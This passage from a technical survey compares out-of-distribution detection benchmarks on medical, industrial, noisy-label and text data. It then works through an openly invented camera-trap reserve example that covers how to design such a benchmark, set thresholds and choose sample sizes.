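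LogitGap, a detector proposed by Liang, Hou and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison of fixed and tuned settings. It scores an image by the gap between its largest logit and the average of the next largest ones, and its only setting is how many logits to include. With ImageNet as the known data, fixing this at 20% of the number of categories gave an average FPR@95 of 75.2% across three outside datasets. Tuning it on at most 100 ID images, plus artificial outliers made by blending and adding noise to their features, gave 74.9%, which is almost the same. However, the paper also shows how the error varies with the setting on the same three datasets, and 20% lies at the edge of the range that worked well, so the test data may have influenced the choice of default.

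### What current suites allow

Zhang and colleagues call tuning on OOD test images an erroneous practice that leads to overoptimistic results. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore sets aside validation images with OOD categories that don't appear in the test. The CIFAR suites use 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories for validation, and the ImageNet suites use 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The software tries each candidate setting and keeps the one with the best validation AUROC for the final test. In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories in the outlier training data also appeared among the OOD test images.

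This is a fair imitation of what an operator can do, since anyone can photograph some things that the classifier doesn't cover. But the validation and test images still share sources. The validation images for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the two near-OOD test sets, and those for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also a far-OOD test set. A search could therefore pick values that suit how those collections were photographed and resized, even if the categories are entirely different.

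On ImageNet, the validation pictures also come from a collection that is easy for detectors, so the search may favour settings that work on distant outsiders over those that work on lookalikes. ODIN beats MSP by about four points on the far group and trails it by one on the near group, which fits this explanation, although ODIN's design might explain the results equally well. A museum that expects lookalike species would do better to tune on described species that its classifier doesn't cover and leave those species out of the final test.

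## Building a benchmark for a stated use

Most of the benchmarks described so far were built from existing image collections. Some researchers have instead chosen a task, such as reading tissue slides or sorting almonds, and collected data to match it. The detectors that score best on ImageNet mostly do not score best on these tests, so someone with a particular use in mind has good reason to build a test for it.

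### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* covers three medical tasks, each with its own classifier. The first sorts small crops from tissue slides into dividing cells, non-dividing cells that look similar, and everything else. The second identifies which instrument, if any, appears in each frame from gallbladder operations. The third uses brain scans to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. The near-OOD inputs include tissue from other cancers, unfamiliar surgical instruments, and brain scans that show strokes or tumours. The far-OOD inputs come from other fields, such as heart scans for the brain classifier.

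The table lists AUROC in percent on the near-OOD inputs for six of the 24 post-hoc detectors. ASH removes the weaker features before it computes an energy score and is among the best detectors on ImageNet.

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| ASH | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
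| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |

On near-OOD ImageNet data, MSP beat the Mahalanobis distance by about 20 points. On the medical data, it trailed by 25 points and was barely better than guessing. The surgery classifier shows one way this happens. It labelled ordinary frames "grasper" with an average confidence of 79%, but gave the same label to robotic tools from operations on pigs with an average confidence of 94%. Any score that treats confidence as familiarity will, on average, rate those robotic tools as more familiar than the ordinary frames.

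The winning detector's score of 96.1% overstates how well it detects unfamiliar cell types. It uses early layers of the network, which respond to colours and edges, and most of the near-OOD tissue came from different scanners or laboratories. On tissue from the same scanner and institution as the training slides, where only the cell type changed, its performance dropped sharply. It also learned how to weight its layers from validation data that included OOD examples from the same collections as the test images. A laboratory could use this detector to warn it when someone changes the scanner, but the detector would be much less useful for finding an unfamiliar tumour.

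One of the far-OOD sets for the surgery classifier consists of 1,000 pictures of bowel polyps, and only ten show an instrument. The classifier gave "no instrument" higher scores on these pictures than on ordinary frames, and *OpenMIBOOD* lists this as a failure of confidence-based detection. But "no instrument" is correct for 990 of the pictures. This may partly explain why ViM did worse on the far surgery data (55.3%) than on the near data.

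### Food on a sorting machine

ICONIC-444, an industrial dataset by Krumpl and colleagues, has four classification tasks, the smallest with 7 kinds of almond product and the largest with 324 foods. For each task, the near-OOD inputs are other foods, and the far-OOD inputs are things like glass, stones and cigarette butts. The benchmark also includes ordinary photographs from four public datasets and 25 kinds of synthetic image that imitate faults such as a broken camera.

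Throwing away 5% of good food is usually unacceptable, so Krumpl and colleagues added FPR@99, which sets the threshold to accept 99% of ID inputs instead of the 95% used in FPR@95. The table gives results on the near-OOD foods in percent, averaged over the four tasks and two network designs. GRAM compares feature correlations at several depths of the network with their range in the training data. OpenMax uses the distance between an input's logits and the average logits of each category.

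| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 | FPR@99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1 | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| OpenMax | 86.5 | 44.1 | 80.2 |
| ViM | 85.5 | 45.4 | 66.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.3 | 48.2 | 68.3 |
| MSP | 79.9 | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| ASH-S | 78.9 | 62.5 | 83.1 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 59.8 | 78.7 |

OpenMax has the second-best AUROC of the 22 detectors and is close to ViM at the 95% threshold, but at the 99% threshold it accepts four in five of the foreign foods. A factory choosing between the two by AUROC would wrongly pick OpenMax. Even GRAM is far from usable. On the almond task, with a small convolutional network and the 95% threshold, it accepted 58% of cigarette butts and 91% of wood pellets.

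Medical and industrial images vary less than ImageNet's (the spread of pixel values is about 0.15, against 0.23). Both teams suggest that feature-based detectors succeed because each category may therefore form a tighter cluster, which makes distance from the cluster informative. Neither team tested the effect of image variation in isolation. The number of categories also seems to matter, since ASH and similar methods overtook ViM and the Mahalanobis distance on the task with 324 food categories.

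Pretraining can matter more than the choice of detector. On the almond task, Krumpl and colleagues trained one small ConvNeXt from scratch and started another from ImageNet weights. ViM's FPR@95 on near-OOD foods was 84.1% with the first network and 30.7% with the second, while GRAM's hardly changed (35.0% and 36.7%), so the order of the two detectors reversed. The benchmark therefore ranks combinations of detector, network and training, rather than detectors alone.

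### Classifiers trained on unreliable labels

Benchmarks usually start from a classifier trained on carefully checked labels, but few organisations can afford to check their labels that well. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained 396 classifiers on correct and incorrect labels and applied 20 post-hoc detectors to each. Some of the incorrect labels came from real annotators or shopping websites, and the rest were artificial. The test labels were always correct.

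The median AUROC across all classifiers and detectors fell by more than five points when only 9% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong. The table gives AUROC in percent for the real labelling errors. Clothing1M consists of product pictures from shopping sites.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, correct labels | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
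|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| KNN | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| MSP | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| ASH | 88.3 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 81.5 | 74.9 |

Detectors based on distances between features performed best, as they did on the medical and industrial data. But each figure is the best result among several network designs and training runs, which favors detectors whose results vary a lot. GRAM, for example, did well on a ResNet-18 but was often worse than guessing on the other two designs.

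Humblot-Renaux and colleagues attribute much of the damage from bad labels to in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong. MSP's median AUROC for separating these images from OOD ones was about 0.5, however accurate the classifier was. A classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels gets few images wrong, so they hardly affect the overall score, but one trained on bad labels gets many more wrong.

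### Tests on text

Results on text depend just as heavily on the choice of outside data. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, studied a language model that summarises BBC news articles. The Mahalanobis distance, applied to the average of the vectors that the model computes for the words of a text, had an FPR@95 of 92.2% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 64.0% on a broader collection of news, 2.4% on Reddit posts and 0.2% on chat conversations. Averaging can hide differences, since a text with the two vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average as one with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Their own detector therefore learns which words to give weight to. It lowered the four rates to 12.9%, 5.8%, 0% and 0%. On a translation task, the gain was much smaller, from 77.1% for the best earlier method to 70.4%.

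A CNN article is still a news article, so by Ahmed and Courville's standard a detector should accept it. The reason to flag it is that the summariser sometimes fails on it, for example by returning a copyright notice for the pictures as the summary. A test that recorded which summaries were bad would measure these failures directly.

*Text Meets Topology* (2025), which deals with documents linked in a network, uses a language model to select unseen categories that are either similar or dissimilar to the known ones. It also tests a language model as the detector, giving it a list of the known categories and an extra answer for texts that fit none of them. *OODBench* (2026) measures how well models that handle pictures and text perform on OOD data, not whether they can flag it.

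### What a flag does and which species are known

The following example builds a benchmark for a species classifier at a nature reserve. The reserve and its figures are invented. Its 60 camera traps take 10,000 photographs a week, and the classifier sorts them into 30 kinds of animal plus "empty".

The builder should begin with what happens after the detector flags an input. At this reserve, a flagged photograph goes to an ecologist, who has time to check 500 a week, and an accepted one goes straight into the population counts. A false alarm takes half a minute of the ecologist's time. A missed newcomer adds a false record to another animal's count and could delay the response to an invasive species. Mixing up two known kinds of deer also makes the counts wrong, so the ecologist wants to see both newcomers and known animals that the classifier mislabels.

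Every test photograph therefore needs two labels, one for whether its species is on the list and one for whether the classifier got it right. This meets the requirement of Jaeger and colleagues that a test for catching errors should use the classifier's actual errors. The two labels also allow separate results for unlisted species and for listed species that the classifier got wrong. These results apply only to this use. A ranger patrol that wanted night-time alarms for poachers would weigh errors very differently and might need a different detector.

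The builder next lists the known categories and writes rules for ambiguous cases. These rules have to settle whether "wild boar" includes striped piglets, whether "cat" includes pets, and whether "empty" is the right answer for a photograph of a tractor. Without the last rule, the test could penalise a detector for accepting correct answers, as in the bowel polyp example. The list gives the semantic labels a definite meaning, which Ahmed and Courville's view requires, but it limits the test to classifiers with the same list.

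If volunteers labelled the training photographs, the builder should leave their mistakes in, because the deployed classifier will learn from the same labels. An expert can estimate the error rate by relabelling a random sample of 500 photographs. If 9% are wrong, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. The test labels all need to be correct. Training on the volunteers' labels makes the test more realistic but harder to compare with others, since a poor score could come from the labels or from the detector. Training a second classifier on corrected labels would separate the two effects, if the reserve can pay for the corrections.

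### Night photographs and new locations

For this use, a detector should accept an infrared photograph of a known animal if the classifier names the animal correctly and flag it otherwise. The same rule applies to photographs from a camera in a new place. The benchmark should report results separately for day and night and for old and new locations. This covers the variety of failure sources that Jaeger and colleagues ask for, but it produces several numbers instead of the single number other papers report.

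To test new locations properly, the builder has to assign whole cameras to training, tuning or testing, because a camera photographs the same trees for months and a network can learn to recognize them. *OpenMIBOOD* similarly keeps each slide and each surgical video within one split. However, all 427 known test frames for its surgery task come from a single operation, so anything peculiar about that operation affects every score. A reserve should spread its test photographs over at least ten or fifteen cameras, even though this leaves fewer cameras for training.

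*OpenMIBOOD* treats changed appearance differently. It measures how well a detector recognises the change, because hospitals often lack the data to train a classifier that copes with a new scanner. A reserve that buys an unfamiliar camera model is in a similar position, but it knows which photographs come from the new model, so it can send them all to the ecologist for the first few weeks without using a detector.

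### Choosing the unseen species

The best source of unseen species is the reserve's own archive, because all of its photographs come from the same cameras. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which introduced ImageNet-X, uses the same reasoning. It splits closely related categories of one dataset into known and unseen groups, with dalmatians in one and Great Pyrenees dogs in the other.

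The builder could leave eight of the 30 species out of training and use them as the unseen species. Jaeger and colleagues chose 40% of the categories at random to hold out in their camera-trap test, but the reserve's eight should include both close relatives of the remaining species and animals that resemble none of them. Results should be reported separately for each degree of similarity. The drawback is that the tested classifier would be trained on 22 species, while the deployed one will be trained on all 30. Repeating the test with a different eight left out would show whether the ranking of detectors depends on the selection, but it would require more training runs.

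The archive can't supply animals that have never visited the reserve. If the ecologist is worried about golden jackals, the photographs have to come from somewhere else, where the cameras and vegetation are different. The builder can control for this by also collecting photographs of known species, such as foxes, from the same outside source. A detector that flags those foxes as often as the jackals is reacting to the location. If the classifier started from pretrained weights, the builder should also note which of the unseen species were in the pretraining data, if that can be determined.

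### Checking the photographs and separating the tuning species

Two people should independently name the animals in every photograph of an unseen species, and a third should settle disagreements. This meets the requirement that no known animal be counted as unseen. Photographs that show a jackal and a deer together belong in a separate group, as do those too blurred for anyone to identify. Deleting the blurred photographs would make the labels cleaner but the test easier than the real task, because the cameras will keep taking them.

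Inspecting every image limits the size of the test. Krumpl and colleagues couldn't inspect all 3.1 million of their images, so they had people who hadn't worked on the collection examine 144 from each category. Of these 63,936 images, 25 contained an unexpected object, or about 0.04%. A controlled supply of pure materials made this low rate possible. Photographs from a forest don't come from a controlled supply, so a few thousand inspected photographs are more useful to the reserve than a million uninspected ones.

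Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether the background was enough to identify the category. They painted over each almond product in plain blue and trained a classifier on what was left. It got 19% right on seven categories, which they regard as guessing. The reserve can run the same test by painting over the animals. If a detector still separates known from unseen species, it is using the location or the time of day, and the builder needs to rebalance the cameras.

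The species used to tune a detector must not appear in the final test. Krumpl and colleagues set aside six non-food categories for tuning. The reserve could set aside four species, including at least two lookalikes, though this would leave four fewer for the test.

### The base rate and the threshold

The base rate should come from field records that include photographs nobody flagged. Suppose ecologists reviewed 40,000 consecutive photographs and found that 80 of them, or 0.2%, showed species not on the list. Counting error alone puts the true rate between about 0.16% and 0.24%, and the rate probably changes with the seasons.

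The test set doesn't have to contain newcomers at that rate. If it has 6,000 photographs of known animals and 1,200 of unseen ones, the builder can count each unseen photograph as a hundredth of a known one, which gives the same 0.2%. *OpenMIBOOD* has the opposite imbalance, with OOD sets on average 3 to 59 times the size of the ID test sets, although its supplement notes that clinics mostly see familiar inputs. Weighted results are more relevant to the reserve but harder to compare with those in other papers.

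At this base rate, a detector that caught 60% of newcomers would find about 12 a week among roughly 500 flags. Reviewing the flags would be worth the ecologist's time only if many of the others were classifier mistakes, which is another reason to record both labels.

The ecologist's 500 checks a week cover 5% of the photographs, so the threshold should accept 95% of known animals. The builder sets it using photographs from the tuning cameras and then keeps it fixed. The test reports the share of photographs the detector flags at the test cameras, which might be 5% by day and 12% at night. *Beyond AUROC & co.* calls for a single threshold that an operator could have set in advance, and this procedure provides one. A sorting plant would choose 99%, for the reasons Krumpl and colleagues give.

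A fixed threshold makes results harder to compare with other work, because most papers choose a new threshold from each test set. The builder can also publish AUROC, the usual FPR@95 and AURC, or better still, the score of every photograph.

### How many photographs are enough

For a measured rate *p* on *n* independent photographs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

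The 95% margin of error was about 4 points for the 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures. If a detector wrongly accepts half of the roughly 92 pictures in one NINCO category, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 92), or about 10 points, so the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

| Unseen photographs | Margin at a rate of 50% | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | one species |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | four lookalike species together |
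| 1,200 | ±2.8 points | twelve species together |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 points | ranking detectors that are close |

These figures assume independent photographs, but a camera trap often takes several pictures during one visit. Suppose 400 photographs come from 80 visits with five pictures each, and the detector's results within a visit have a correlation of 0.8. The 400 photographs then carry as much information as 400 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 95 independent ones, and the margin is ±10 points instead of ±4.9. The builder should keep one picture from each visit and use the number of visits as the sample size. Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by photographing each object once.

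The benchmark also needs enough photographs of known animals, because they determine the threshold. With 1,500 independent visits, a threshold meant to flag 5% of known animals could flag between 3.9% and 6.1%, or 390 to 610 photographs a week. The brain-scan task in *OpenMIBOOD* has 181 known test scans, so its 95% threshold depends on about nine of them, and the margin of error on its 5% rejection rate is ±3.2 points. For a 99% threshold, estimating the 1% rejection rate to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 independent photographs.

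Comparing two detectors takes fewer, as long as both score the same photographs. Suppose that detector A misses 200 of 400 unseen visits and detector B misses 176, a difference of 6 points. Their separate margins overlap, but only the visits on which they disagree matter for the comparison. If A alone misses *b* visits and B alone misses *c*, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

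With *b* = 42 and *c* = 18, the difference is 6 points and the margin is ±3.7, so B is probably better. With *b* = 92 and *c* = 68, the difference is still 6 points but the margin is ±6.2, so the result could be chance.

More photographs of the same species won't show how the detector will do on a species outside the test. If miss rates vary between species with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 12 species has a standard error of about 7 points, however many photographs there are of each. That estimate holds only if the 12 resemble the species that will appear later. With 1,200 visits, a builder could cover 24 species at 50 visits each, which would lower the standard error to about 5 points. But the margin for any single species would then be ±14 points, too wide to tell whether the detector is reliable on jackals.
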